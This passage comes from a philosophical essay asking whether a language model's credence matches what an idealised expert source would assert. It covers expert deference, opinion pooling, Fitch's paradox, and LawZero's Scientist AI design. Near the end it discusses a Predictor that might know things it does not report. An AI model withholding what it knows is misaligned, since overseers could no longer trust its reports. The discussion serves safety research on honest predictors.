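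*Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* develops an idealized expert of this kind by identifying the chances at a given time with the credences of a perfect reasoner who knows everything anyone could find out then. It also answers an objection that amounts to the private-evidence problem. If you are certain that something is true and its chance is below 1, it seems you shouldn't defer to the chance. The paper replies that a rational person who is certain of something gives no credence to its chance being below 1, because deferring to this reasoner makes sense only if she is at least as well informed as you are.

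The paper's account also suggests that an imagined expert knows enough if telling her any of what the model knows wouldn't change her credences. The perfect reasoner meets this test for any fact about the past or present, because her credences already take it into account. For an expert who meets it for everything the model knows, π(p given X) equals π(p), so treating her as an expert is the same as treating her as a guru. But according to the paper, even a perfect reasoner may have no precise credence in some statements, if the available facts don't settle one, and then there is no single number for the model's credence to equal.

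The reply also works for analysts. Suppose the model and a spectroscopist have both read the same printout, which contains a peak that could be a real signal or an instrument fault. She can tell which it is, and the model can't. The model gives probability 2/3 to her credence being 0.95 and 1/3 to it being 0.2. If it trusts her judgement, its own credence should be 0.7, and learning hers would change it even though both have read the same printout.

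This reply works less well for mathematics, even though better reasoning from the same evidence would seem to matter most there. A model might be 70% confident that a large number is prime and defer to a mathematician who can check. But coherence, taken strictly, requires a credence of 1 in every mathematical truth, so such a model doesn't satisfy the third premise of the deflationary argument. The defender would need a weaker notion of coherence that allows a model to be uncertain about facts that follow from its evidence.

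These cases show that the equality can be both true and informative, but they help less with interpreting a probe. A researcher who finds an internal quantity that seems to track an expert's opinion still has to establish that the expert has all the model's relevant evidence, and may not know what that evidence is. Writing "an expert who knows everything you know" in a prompt might not help, since the model could respond by simulating an unusually well-read person. Elga adds that even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because nobody can be certain of their own ability to pick good advisers. This doubt applies to any real writer the model might use as a stand-in for the expert, though not to an imagined expert stipulated to be perfect.

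### Knowledge spread across many writers

A model can know more than any single writer just by reading all of them, without running experiments of its own. The distinction between truth and what a source would say can therefore matter even if a defender of the claim takes the best-informed writer as the source.

Suppose three chemists each start with a credence of 0.5 that the salt dissolves. Each runs a different test, raises her credence to 0.7, and publishes the result. A credence of 0.7 is odds of 7:3. If the test results are independent given whether the salt dissolves, the odds multiply to 343:27, a credence of about 0.93. A model that has read all three papers and combined them correctly is therefore more confident than any of the chemists. A chemist who asserts only claims in which her credence is above 0.8 would decline to say whether the salt dissolves, but the three could confidently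 assert that it does if they shared their results.

The defender could reply that a writer could have the model's knowledge, since a fourth chemist might read all three papers and write a review. That is true, but it makes the defender's claim much less useful. On many narrow questions nobody has written the review, and a probe that tracked any actual writer's opinion would give 0.7. A developer who wanted the 0.93 would have to imagine a reviewer who had read everything the model has read, and the dilemma applies to that reviewer too.

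How much more confident the model should be than each writer depends on where the writers' evidence came from. If all three chemists formed their opinions from the same test, the evidence supports only 0.7. If two of them ran separate tests and the third relied on one of those, it supports odds of 49:9, or a probability of about 0.84. Training text contains a lot of copying, so a model that treated every repetition as independent evidence would become far too confident.

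The model's estimate also depends on how it combines opinions. Owain Evans suggests that a model pools many human answers, with more weight on the truthful sources. If this means a weighted average, three opinions of 0.7 will average to 0.7 whatever their weights.

Averaging also conflicts with deferring to the writers individually. Suppose two of the chemists, Ana and Ben, each ran a test that could instead have lowered their credence to 0.3. A model that starts at 0.5 and defers to Ana moves to 0.7 when given her credence of 0.7. It should then assign probability 0.58 to Ben being at 0.7 and 0.42 to his being at 0.3. Multiplying the odds gives a credence of about 0.84 if they agree and 0.5 if they don't, so the expected credence is 0.7, which matches the model's current estimate as it should. Averaging the two opinions gives 0.7 if they agree and 0.5 if they don't, so the expected credence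 is only 0.616. A model that averaged would be incoherent, because its estimate after Ana's opinion would be higher than the expected value of its estimate after Ben's.

Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, shows that the conflict is general. Unless you are sure that two forecasters will agree, you can't coherently defer to each of them and also settle on a weighted average of their forecasts. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extend the result to more ways of combining opinions. They also explore nonconvex pooling as a way to avoid the conflict. In nonconvex pooling, the combined credence can lie outside the range of the individual ones. For example, multiplying the odds turns three credences of 0.7 into one of 0.93.

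### Experts who doubt themselves

An expert can also lack information about her own reliability. Dorst and colleagues call an expert modest if she isn't certain that her opinions deserve deference. Suppose the evidence about the salt is hard to interpret. The correct reading of it supports a credence of 0.7 if the salt dissolves and 0.3 if it doesn't. The expert always reads the evidence correctly but can't be sure that she has. When her credence is 0.7, she thinks the correct one might be 0.3.

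A model that knows all this can't defer to her in the usual sense. If it learns that her credence is 0.7, it should become certain that the salt dissolves, because she has that credence only if it does. By learning her credence, the model also learns that her reading is correct, which she doesn't know. This is much the same problem as the one with the ten coin tosses, and philosophers have applied Hall's solution to it. Under the principle New Reflection, the model should adopt the credence she would have after learning that her reading was correct, which is 1.

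Dorst and colleagues argue that New Reflection isn't enough, because it also permits deference to the expert described earlier, whose credence that the salt will dissolve is 0.2 if it will and 0.8 if it won't. She too would become certain of the truth if she learned that her credence was the expert's, but until then she considers the false answer more likely.

They propose a principle called Total Trust instead. For any quantity, if the model learns that the expert's estimate is at least t, its own estimate should be at least t. A probability is an estimate of a quantity that is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so for a single statement the condition is:

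P(p given π(p) ≥ t) ≥ t

Suppose the model's credence that the salt dissolves is 0.6. The expert's credence is always at least 0.3, so learning this leaves the model's credence at 0.6, which is above 0.3. Learning that her credence is above 0.3 would imply that the salt dissolves and raise the model's credence to 1, which meets any threshold. The model also passes this check for the claim that the salt doesn't dissolve, in which its credence is 0.4. Because there are only these two possibilities, no other quantity can fail the check, so the model trusts the expert fully.

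But the model's expectation of the expert's credence is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. For a model with credence c, the expectation is 0.3 + 0.4c, which equals c only at 0.5. The model satisfies Total Trust at any credence from 0.3 to 0.7, and at either end of that range its credence and its expectation differ by 0.12.

Dorst and colleagues prove that you have Total Trust in an expert if and only if you prefer to let her make any decision for you, using her credences and your goals. Suppose a bet costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if the salt dissolves. The model's expected gain is 10 cents if it takes the bet and 30 cents if it leaves the choice to the expert, who would take the bet only when the salt dissolves.

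You also have Total Trust in an expert exactly when you expect her estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. By the model's probabilities, the expected squared error is 0.24 for its own credence and 0.09 for the expert's. *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance* connects trust with accuracy in a similar way for a single question.

A model's credence therefore doesn't have to equal its expectation of an expert's credence for the model to trust her, and equality doesn't guarantee trust. But the model doesn't have Total Trust in the chemist who missed the test result. Its credence that the salt dissolves is 0.9 and hers is 0.5, so it expects decisions based on its own credence to turn out better.

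Trusting an expert about each statement separately isn't always enough for trusting her decisions. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possibilities, which could be that the salt dissolves completely, partly or not at all. The model gives these probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. The expert's credences depend on which is true:

| What the salt does | Her credence in completely | Her credence in partly | Her credence in not at all |
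|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolves completely | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Dissolves partly | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Doesn't dissolve | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The model passes the threshold test for every statement about the salt, even if we assume some other statement is true. One bet wins $29 if the salt dissolves completely, loses $3 if it dissolves partly, and loses $13 if it doesn't dissolve. The expert would accept the bet in all three cases, but by the model's probabilities it has an expected loss of 26 cents. A researcher who tested the model's trust one statement at a time would miss this disagreement.

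Self-doubt distorts predicted assertion less than it distorts expected credence. If the expert whose credence is 0.7 or 0.3 asserts whatever she thinks more likely than not, she says that the salt dissolves exactly when it does. She is therefore an ideal source as defined here, even though she is never more than 70% sure of what she says. The model's predicted assertion for her is 0.6, the same as its credence. If she spoke only when she was more than 80% sure, the predicted assertion would be 0.

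An expert whose credence reveals the truth perfectly is an extreme case, but ordinary underconfidence has a similar effect. Suppose a cautious chemist is judging whether a salt will dissolve. Her credence is always either 0.7 or 0.3, and it leans the right way nine times in ten, whether or not the salt dissolves. If a model's estimate that the salt will dissolve is 0.6, the expected value of her credence is about 0.53. Given the information that her credence is 0.7, the model's estimate should rise to about 0.93, well above hers.

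## Statements that no ideal source could assert

We can imagine the perfectly reliable chemist answering a question about a salt without changing the correct answer. But some questions are about who exists, what people know or what anyone ever says. Because the chemist would herself exist, know things and answer questions, imagining her may change the correct answers to these. Philosophers discussed this problem long before language models, in a debate about whether truth is what inquirers would accept under ideal conditions.

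### Truth as what ideal inquirers would accept

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), identified truth with the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His model was science, where people measured the speed of light in several ways, such as from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and their results drew closer together as each method improved. One objection is that some facts are lost for good, such as what was in the vanished books of the ancients. Peirce replied that we should not suppose that any clear question would stay unanswered if people investigated for long enough. He pointed out that a few years earlier, nobody would have expected to learn what stars are made of.

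Peirce expected this agreement to come about. On the more cautious view now named after him, a statement is true if and only if inquirers *would* believe it under ideal conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, isn't sure that Peirce ever held this view. Hilary Putnam came close to it in 1981, when he called truth "an idealization of rational acceptability" and compared ideal conditions to frictionless surfaces, which nobody can produce. He later explained that he hadn't meant one set of conditions suited to every question. Being in his study with the lights on, good eyesight and a clear head is enough to judge whether there is a chair in it.

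Wright's *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) developed superassertibility, a related notion he had introduced a few years earlier. A statement is superassertible if people can find a justification for it that would survive any amount of further scrutiny and any improvement in their information. A statement can meet this condition even if inquiry never reaches a final state. A true statement isn't superassertible if all the evidence for it has vanished, although an ideal source would still assert it.

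All three ideas tie truth to a favourable verdict, as the deflationary argument does, but they explain the connection in the opposite order. Peirce and Putnam start with inquirers and their methods, and use the inquirers' verdict to explain truth. The deflationary argument starts with truth and defines the ideal source as someone whose assertions match it, so the ideal source cannot be wrong. Like the view named after Peirce, though, it depends on what someone would say if they were there to be asked.

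### Fitch's argument

In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that threatens any theory on which every truth is knowable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) traces it to an anonymous referee's report of 1945, whose author turned out to be another logician, Alonzo Church. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that for every truth, someone could know it at some time.
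2. Suppose also that p is true but nobody ever knows it.
3. Then "p, and nobody ever knows p" is true, so by step 1 someone could know it.
4. That person would know p, because knowing that two things are both true involves knowing each of them.
5. They would also know that nobody ever knows p. People can only know what is true, so nobody ever knows p.
6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so the suppositions in steps 1 and 2 can't both be right.

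If every truth is knowable, then each truth is known by someone at some time, including the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head. Philosophers still disagree about whether the proof of this contains a mistake. Timothy Williamson thinks it doesn't, and regards the result as an embarrassment for certain theories rather than a paradox. Superassertibility has the same problem, since nobody could have evidence for "p, and nobody ever has evidence for p" without making it false.

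Some statements might be true even though an ideal source could never assert them. Take the statement "This salt dissolves in ethanol, and nobody ever asserts that it does", said of an obscure salt. Suppose the model's credence that the salt dissolves is 0.7, and its credence that nobody will ever say so, if it does dissolve, is 0.9. Its credence in the whole statement is then 0.63. But a perfectly reliable chemist can't assert the statement, because she would be asserting that the salt dissolves, which would make the second half false. The predicted probability that she asserts it is therefore 0.

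The proof that the two probabilities are equal still holds here. If the chemist is ideal, has been asked about the statement and doesn't assert it, the statement must be false, which means that either the salt doesn't dissolve or somebody, at some time, says that it does. A coherent model that is certain of her presence and her reliability gives probability 0 to both the statement and her assertion of it. But this result doesn't help a developer who wanted to know about the 0.63.

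The problem is worse when a statement mentions the chemist's own answer, as in "The chemist will not assert this sentence." If she asserts it, she asserts a falsehood, and if she doesn't, she fails to assert a truth. Nobody can be an ideal source about this sentence, so the first premise of the deflationary argument fails. A coherent model's credence in the sentence must be 1 minus the probability it assigns to her asserting it. Both numbers could be 0.5, but even then the model would be certain that her answer doesn't match the facts.

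A colleague of the chemist could truthfully assert the sentence, so it is not itself paradoxical. "Nobody knows this sentence to be true" is more puzzling. If somebody knew it, it would be true, and then nobody would know it. So nobody knows it. But that reasoning looks like a proof of the sentence, and anyone who follows a proof would seem to know its conclusion.

### The conditional fallacy

In 1978 Robert Shope named the "conditional fallacy", in which a philosopher equates a statement with a claim about what would happen under certain conditions, and overlooks that those conditions could affect whether the statement is true. For example, it would be a mistake to define "the fridge is dark inside" as "anyone who opened the door would see darkness", because opening the door turns on the light.

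Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, illustrate the conditional fallacy with a theory of knowledge. According to the theory, a justified belief is knowledge as long as no further truth would undermine it if the person had good reason to believe that truth. Suppose it is raining in Oslo and Mia has no opinion about the weather there. She presumably knows that she doesn't believe it is raining there. But if she came to believe it, with good reason, she would no longer be justified in thinking she lacked that belief. The theory therefore implies, absurdly, that Mia doesn't know she lacks it.

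The view named after Peirce commits the fallacy with the statement "Conditions will never be ideal." This is very probably true, but inquirers under ideal conditions would reject it, so the view counts it as false. The same problem arises for the deflationary argument with the statement "There is no ideal source." A model's credence in this statement might be 0.99, while its predicted probability that an ideal source would assert it is 0.

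The philosopher Alvin Plantinga had used the opposite statement, "Conditions are ideal," in 1982. Suppose that, necessarily, a statement is true if and only if inquirers would believe it under ideal conditions. Under ideal conditions, "Conditions are ideal" would be true, and inquirers would believe it, since on this view they would believe every truth. The statement therefore passes the test for truth, so conditions are already ideal. With one more principle of logic, Plantinga concluded that conditions are *necessarily* ideal, which requires an ideal knower who couldn't have failed to exist. No human being qualifies. Plantinga's answer, quoted on the philosophy blog exapologist (2009), was that people can sensibly hold this view of truth "by being theists."

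Wright observes that this reasoning must be flawed, because it would also prove that an omniscient being exists from the harmless idea that such a being would believe all truths and nothing else. The deflationary argument has a similar problem. An ideal source would say yes if asked whether any ideal sources exist, so anyone who read the model's credence off its predicted assertion would conclude that the model was certain that an ideal source exists.

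Putnam's switch to different conditions for different topics blocks Plantinga's version of the argument, because the right conditions for judging whether a chair is in the study may not be the right ones for judging whether *those conditions* are good. Brogaard and Salerno found a statement that avoids this problem: "Conditions are ideal for determining whether some statement is true." Any conditions ideal for judging this statement make it true. By reasoning like Plantinga's, the statement is then necessarily true, so a universe that never contained a thinking being is impossible. Few people would want a theory of truth to imply this, even though it isn't theism.

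Wright's repair is to move the supposition to the front. Instead of saying that a statement is true if and only if inquirers would believe it under good conditions, one says that under good conditions it would be true if and only if they believed it. Likewise, an omniscient being would believe whatever would be true if that being existed. The statement about the obscure salt then causes no trouble, because under good conditions it would be false and nobody would believe it. With E for an ideal source existing and hearing the question, the corresponding equation is:

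P(A given E) = P(p given E)

This is all that the proof about the chemist established. How useful it is depends on how far P(p given E) is from P(p).

### When the source's existence is evidence

The two can be far apart even if an ideal source could assert p without any contradiction. Let p be the claim that a fire destroyed a town's archive, and suppose the model's credence in p is 0.5. The ideal source is a historian who is never wrong about the town. Such a historian is more likely to exist if the archive survived, so the model gives her existence a probability of 0.1 if p is true and 0.4 if it is false:

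| | Historian exists | No such historian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire destroyed the archive | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Archive survived | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Given that the historian exists, the probability of p is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. She asserts p exactly when it is true, so the predicted probability that she asserts it is also 0.2. A developer who asked the model only what she would say would get 0.2, even though the model's own credence in p was 0.5.

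The ideal source's existence multiplies the odds of p by 0.1 / 0.4, taking them from 1:1 to 1:4. Anyone who knew this ratio could multiply the odds by four to recover the original credence. If the two probabilities were 0.39 and 0.40 instead, the predicted assertion would be about 0.494, close enough to 0.5 to need no correction. For "there is no ideal source", the ratio is 0, so the original credence can't be recovered.

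Unlike the person who opens the fridge, the historian has no effect on what she reports. Her existence is only evidence about it. If we instead imagined adding her to the world without changing the probability of the fire, p would stay at 0.5. But a language model that predicts her words from a transcript has to treat her presence there as information, so the first approach, which counts her existence as evidence, seems closer to what the model does.

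This case also limits a well-known reply to Fitch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Neil Tennant's proposal to claim only that truths are knowable when knowing them wouldn't involve a contradiction. Critics call the restriction ad hoc. A defender of the deflationary argument can accept a similar one because they aren't defending a theory of truth. It would exclude the statement about the obscure salt but not the archive.

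### A source outside the world

The defender could answer that the ideal source is a device, like the narrator of a novel, and isn't meant to live in the world she describes. A narrator can write "He never told anyone, and nobody ever found out" without making it false, because the narrator isn't one of the people in the story.

Dorothy Edgington gave a similar reply to Fitch in 1985, distinguishing the situation someone knows about from the situation they are in when they know it. An onlooker at a card game can know that John has the best hand and that none of the players knows this. A chemist outside our world could say that the obscure salt dissolves and that nobody in our world ever says so, and she could also say that our world contains no ideal source. The existence of a historian outside our world would be no evidence about the archive, so the predicted assertion would return to 0.5.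 The sentence "The chemist won't assert this sentence" remains a problem wherever the chemist is, but the defender can exclude statements about the source without giving up much.

Williamson objects that someone in another possible world would need a way to think about ours in particular. If she says "the actual world", she means her own, and nothing that happens here affects her. Edgington later answered that this person could share the relevant part of our world's history. But a source with a history may again be more likely to exist if the archive survived. Language models raise a practical form of Williamson's problem, since a prompt written in a narrator's voice may not settle whether the narrator is describing our world or an invented one, where the salt dissolves if the narrator says it does.

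Suppose the defender avoids all this by stipulating that the source has no location, history or evidence, and simply asserts whatever is true of our world. Then "the source would assert p" seems to mean the same as "p is true". Wright similarly argues that if ideal conditions are just whatever it takes to get the facts right, even someone who thinks truth has nothing to do with evidence can accept the theory. The defender faces the same choice as with evidence the expert lacks, between a trivial equality and a false one. Triviality would have defeated Putnam's purpose, which was to explain truth. Someone who only wants the model's estimate to equal the expert's credence can accept a trivial equality, but can't also claim that talk of sources makes talk of truth unnecessary.

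### Which ordinary questions are affected

As Wright says, there must be countless truths of Fitch's kind, because there are countless facts that nobody will ever bother to check. Hardly anyone asks about them in that form, though, and whether a salt dissolves doesn't depend on whether a well-informed person is there to say so. Most questions in chemistry, geography and history are like this. Wright discusses whether Lizzie Borden, whom a jury acquitted in 1893, killed her parents with an axe. The best-placed source would be a witness or Borden herself. Borden is the safer choice, because a witness's presence might have prevented the killing.

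Statements about what people know are the most common exception. Suppose a model's credence is 0.98 that nobody alive knows where Genghis Khan is buried. A living source who could answer every question would know where he is buried, which would make the statement false, so she would deny it. A source who was ideal only on the question of what people have found out could truthfully assert it. A developer would therefore do better to imagine this narrower source. Putnam's switch to topic-specific conditions helps here, although it didn't save his account of truth.

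The archive example belongs to a second group, in which the truth of a statement affects who is left to report it. A well-informed source on whether a shipwreck killed everyone on board is more likely to exist if someone survived. Cover-ups and deleted records have the same effect.

Forecasts can be affected too, if people hear the source's answer and act on it. Suppose a bank's customers know that a forecaster is never wrong, and someone asks her whether the bank will fail this week. If she says yes, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if she says no, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either answer would be correct, so her reliability doesn't determine which one she gives. The model might have put the chance of failure at 0.05 before anyone asked her, but once she is asked, that chance depends on which answer she chooses.

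## Telling truth from a source's opinion by causes and correlations

On most subjects, the facts influence what people say, but not the other way around. There are exceptions, such as a forecast that makes a bank fail. A perfectly reliable chemist's answer about whether a salt dissolves can therefore have the same probability as the fact it reports and still be a different variable. Changing whether the salt dissolves would change the chemist's answer, but making the chemist give a different answer would not affect the salt.

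### Bribes and other interference

Suppose a chemist is about to test whether a salt dissolves in a flask of ethanol. Someone could bribe her to say that it does. They could also mislead her by secretly giving her a different salt, or they could add water to the flask, since many salts dissolve in water but not in ethanol.

| Interference | Whether the salt dissolves in the flask | Her credence | Her answer |
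|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing her | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change |
| Giving her a different salt | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |
| Adding water to the flask | Can change | Can change | Can change |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this, in which do(A) means that someone has made A happen, whatever would have happened otherwise. Suppose the model's credence that the salt dissolves is 0.7, and the chemist normally answers correctly nine times in ten. Then:

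P(p given A) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.95

P(p given do(A)) = 0.7

An honest yes raises the model's credence to 0.95. A yes that someone has paid for tells the model nothing about the salt.

A defender of the deflationary argument can correctly reply that a chemist who takes bribes isn't an ideal source, so the proof that P(A) = P(p) is unaffected. But the equality then depends on nobody interfering with the source, and training text contains plenty of interference, such as advertisements and forced confessions. To predict both a forced confession and the evidence that later clears the suspect, a model has to keep track of what the suspect said separately from what happened.

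Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on a model by changing the source of a claim but not the claim itself. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, asked models to check social media posts and varied the profile of the person posting. When they gave the poster two earlier posts that fact-checkers had rated false, all seven commercial models they tested became more doubtful. Doubt rose by 1.3 to 7 points on the six models that gave ratings from 0 to 100.

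This doesn't show that the models were estimating the poster's opinion instead of the truth, because a bad track record is evidence against a claim and a good estimate of the truth should respond to it. A poster's job is weaker evidence, and changing it had little effect. Only one training recipe, which was openly published, made models more suspicious of people with lower-status jobs, and by less than a percentage point.

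### The missing cookies

Keeping track of facts also helps a text predictor. For example, suppose a story has a mother who bakes cookies and children who all say they want to eat the cookies in the kitchen. They don't know that their father has already eaten them. When the children go into the kitchen, a good predictor should predict a next sentence in which they find no cookies. A model that tracked only the children's opinions would get this wrong, because every child believed the cookies were there.

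It is simpler for a model to learn one account of how the world works, and store how each story departs from it, than to learn a separate version of reality for each narrator and for each story that a character tells within a story. Even fantasy novels usually change only a few things about the world. The narrator knows about the father, so the model might be tracking the narrator's opinion, but that would require the more complicated approach.

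This is a good argument for separating facts from the opinions of characters. It is less effective against an ideal source, because a narrator is an ideal source about the story being told. A laboratory notebook is a better test. Suppose a chemist in 1990 writes that she is 90% sure a salt will dissolve, while a model that has read later research gives this a probability of 0.2. If her next entry will accurately record what happened, the model should also give a probability of 0.2 to that entry saying the salt dissolved, so her stated opinion is a poor guide even to what she will write next.

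People who regard language models purely as simulators of writers think instead that, at least in a base model (one trained only to predict text), the nearest thing to knowledge would be a pooled human opinion, because the model can check human opinion only against more human text. The model would work out this pooled opinion first and then adjust it to suit the person who is speaking. If so, researchers should look for it about halfway through the model's layers, the successive stages in which it processes text.

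A more refined version of this view drops the idea of averaging. A model that reasons from evidence can reach conclusions that differ from everyone's opinion. For example, three chemists who are each 70% confident can jointly support a credence of 93%. If the training text contains enough evidence for a fact, and the fact helps with prediction, a large model might discover it before any human does. Accepting this version means accepting most of what the cookie story was meant to show.

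Even on the refined view, researchers probably could not easily find the facts in a model. To predict text, a model also needs to know Catholic theology and vampire lore, and it may store "vampires fear garlic" in much the same way as "salt dissolves in water". The only difference might be in the machinery that determines when each applies. Researchers who found a stored statement would also have to study that machinery before concluding that the model treats the statement as true.

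### What a very good source leaves unexplained

The pattern of agreement between sources can also distinguish a fact from one source's report of it. Suppose two chemists, Cara and Dan, each judge correctly whether a statement is true 80% of the time, and a reference work, R, is correct 95% of the time. The three sources' errors are independent given the truth, and each statement has a prior probability of 0.5.

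If R asserts p, then p is true with probability 0.95. The probability that Cara also asserts p is:

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

It is the same for Dan. The probability that both assert p is:

0.95 × 0.64 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.61

If R's verdict fully explained the agreement between Cara and Dan, their answers would be independent given that verdict, and the probability of both asserting p would be 0.77 × 0.77, or about 0.593. The actual probability is about 0.017 higher because R sometimes makes mistakes. When R wrongly asserts p, Cara and Dan both tend to deny it, so they agree more often than R's verdict alone would explain.

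The excess equals r(1 − r) × 0.6², where r is R's accuracy and 0.6 is the difference between how often each chemist asserts true statements and false ones. It shrinks quickly as R improves:

| Accuracy of R | Each chemist asserts p | Both assert p | Both, if R explained their agreement | Excess | Statements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.593 | 0.017 | 430 |
| 99% | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.630 | 0.0036 | 8,400 |
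| 99.9% | 0.7994 | 0.6394 | 0.6390 | 0.00036 | 800,000 |
| 100% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | No number is enough |

The last column gives roughly how many of R's assertions someone would have to check for the excess to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. No amount of such data can distinguish an ideal source's opinion from the truth, but if the source is excellent and not ideal, a few hundred or a few thousand assertions may be enough.

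A model in training would face the same limits. Suppose R asserts p while Cara and Dan both deny it, which happens in 7% of the cases where R asserts p. The probability that p is true then falls to 0.54, and a fourth chemist who is right 80% of the time should assert p with probability 0.53. A model that relied on R alone would predict 0.77. Training to reduce such errors would favor a variable for the fact itself. If R were 99.9% accurate, the two predictions would be 0.79 and 0.80, so separating the fact from R's verdict would improve the model's predictions very little.

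An excess doesn't prove that the leftover agreement comes from the truth. Suppose R is perfect, but Dan copies Cara's answer a tenth of the time. If R asserts p, each chemist still asserts it with probability 0.8, but both do so with probability 0.656 instead of 0.64. This excess of 0.016 is almost the same as the one R's mistakes produced. The test therefore requires an independent reason to think the sources don't share their errors.

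If they don't, we can even work out how accurate they are without knowing any of the right answers. In the original example, Cara and Dan agree with each other on 68% of statements, and each agrees with R on 77%. Doubling an agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.36 for the two chemists and 0.54 for either chemist with R. Each number is the product of the two sources' scores, where a source's score is twice its accuracy minus 1. R's score is therefore the square root of 0.54 × 0.54 / 0.36, which is 0.9, so R is 95% accurate.

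The same agreement rates would arise if R were wrong 95% of the time and the chemists were wrong 80% of the time, so someone has to know that the sources do better than chance. A shared mistake is harder to deal with. If Cara, Dan and R all learned from the same flawed textbook, the single hidden variable that the calculation finds behind their answers would be the textbook's answer, and the calculation would measure how faithfully each of them reproduces it.

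### Separate syntax for facts and claims

Scientist AI, a design from the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, would include hidden variables for facts in a model's training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory. The design's main component, the Predictor, receives a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad prior and the training data by the laws of probability.

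Before training, a separate process rewrites the data so that every record has one of two forms. The first, factual syntax, is for direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. If the Flat Earth Society states that the earth is accelerating upwards, the process records only that the society stated this, which is true. The process also uses a communication act whenever there is doubt.

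Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded LawZero, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that even if many people said the earth is flat, the Predictor would not have to believe them, because it could find a better explanation for their claims, such as their belonging to a group with false beliefs. The same reasoning would stop it from treating Dan's copied answers as new evidence.

On many subjects, including most of history and psychology, the data contain claims but few direct measurements. The Predictor might therefore learn to treat "x is true" as meaning "people say x". To prevent this, the design adds a second component, the Explainer, which proposes latent statements, whose truth the data don't show directly, that might account for each record. For a record of Dan claiming that the salt dissolves, the Explainer must propose "the salt dissolves" and could also propose "Dan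 sells the salt". The Predictor then assigns each statement a probability, and training adjusts those probabilities according to how well they explain the data.

Users could then ask about the salt in factual syntax, or use the other syntax to ask what Dan would say. They wouldn't have to describe an ideal chemist in a prompt and hope that the model simulates the right person. The deflationary argument's equation can still hold, because a fact and an ideal source's assertion of it can have equal probabilities despite their different syntax.

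The design also treats the Predictor's forecasts as interventions. When more than one forecast would prove accurate, as in the bank's case, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate code with explicit rules that people can inspect. That code could be written to choose the safer forecast. Training does not reward the Predictor for the effects of its forecasts.

### What Bengio and colleagues prove and what they assume

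Bengio and colleagues distinguish their formal results from the premises they support only informally. The main parts have the following status:

| Part of the case | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior doesn't favour one future over another that the prior treats as equivalent | Proved within the mathematical framework |
| The Predictor is rarely confident when the ideal posterior isn't | Proved, assuming that training brings the two close together on almost all the questions people ask |
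| The Predictor's verdicts approach the posterior's on observable statements that the data settle | Proved as a limit, with enough informative data and computation |
| Training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor | An upper limit on the probability is proved under stated conditions; its being small is argued informally |
| The best explanations of the data usually give facts a central role | Assumed |
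| Statements in factual syntax have their intended meaning | Assumed |
| Software can sort raw text into the two forms | Required, but without a completed algorithm |

The second result uses a precise definition of failure. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 0.95 while the posterior gives it less than 0.9, or makes the corresponding mistake near zero. If training brings the two probabilities close enough together on nearly all questions, such failures must be rare. The proof takes only a few lines because this assumption nearly implies the conclusion.

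These proofs compare the Predictor with an ideal posterior over statements whose meanings are already fixed, so none of them shows that the latent variable for "the salt dissolves" represents the salt rather than expert opinion about it. Whether training gives the statements those meanings depends on the two assumptions in the table.

The assumption that facts play a central role is plausible for much the same reason that the three-source test works. Facts usually help cause what people say, and a single fact about a compound can explain claims in many papers and several languages. Facts also constrain one another, whereas records of what two people said can both be true even if the people contradict each other. A model that used facts to explain the data would therefore need fewer separate explanations.

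This argument is weakest where sources share their mistakes. If every handbook copied the same wrong solubility for a salt, a variable for the accepted value would explain their contents better than the salt's actual solubility would. Measurements could reveal the difference, and Bengio and colleagues rely on the data containing enough varied evidence to do so. But if nobody has measured the salt or anything that depends on its solubility, the data may favour the wrong answer. The ideal posterior would then be wrong, and a Predictor that matched it perfectly would be just as wrong.

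An audience member at Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge) asked which part of the programme might prove hardest. Bengio said that the meaning of latent variables might drift, and that he couldn't completely rule this out. He suggested checking whether the Predictor uses these variables as an ordinary language model would. This check could catch a Predictor that had developed its own meaning for "dissolves", but it might miss one that confused truth with accepted opinion if the ordinary model did the same.

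Bengio also acknowledged that the Predictor might know something and not report it. In the worst case, it would confirm only what humans could have worked out from the evidence, and answer "unknown" to everything else. He argued that its confident answers would still be trustworthy, given enough data and computation, and that people could treat an "unknown" about possible harm as a reason not to act. This may be enough for blocking dangerous actions, but it doesn't solve the original problem of learning what a model knows beyond the experts. Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partly solves the guarded-diamond problem, since the Predictor could hold beliefs that it can't express in words.

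### How to test the design

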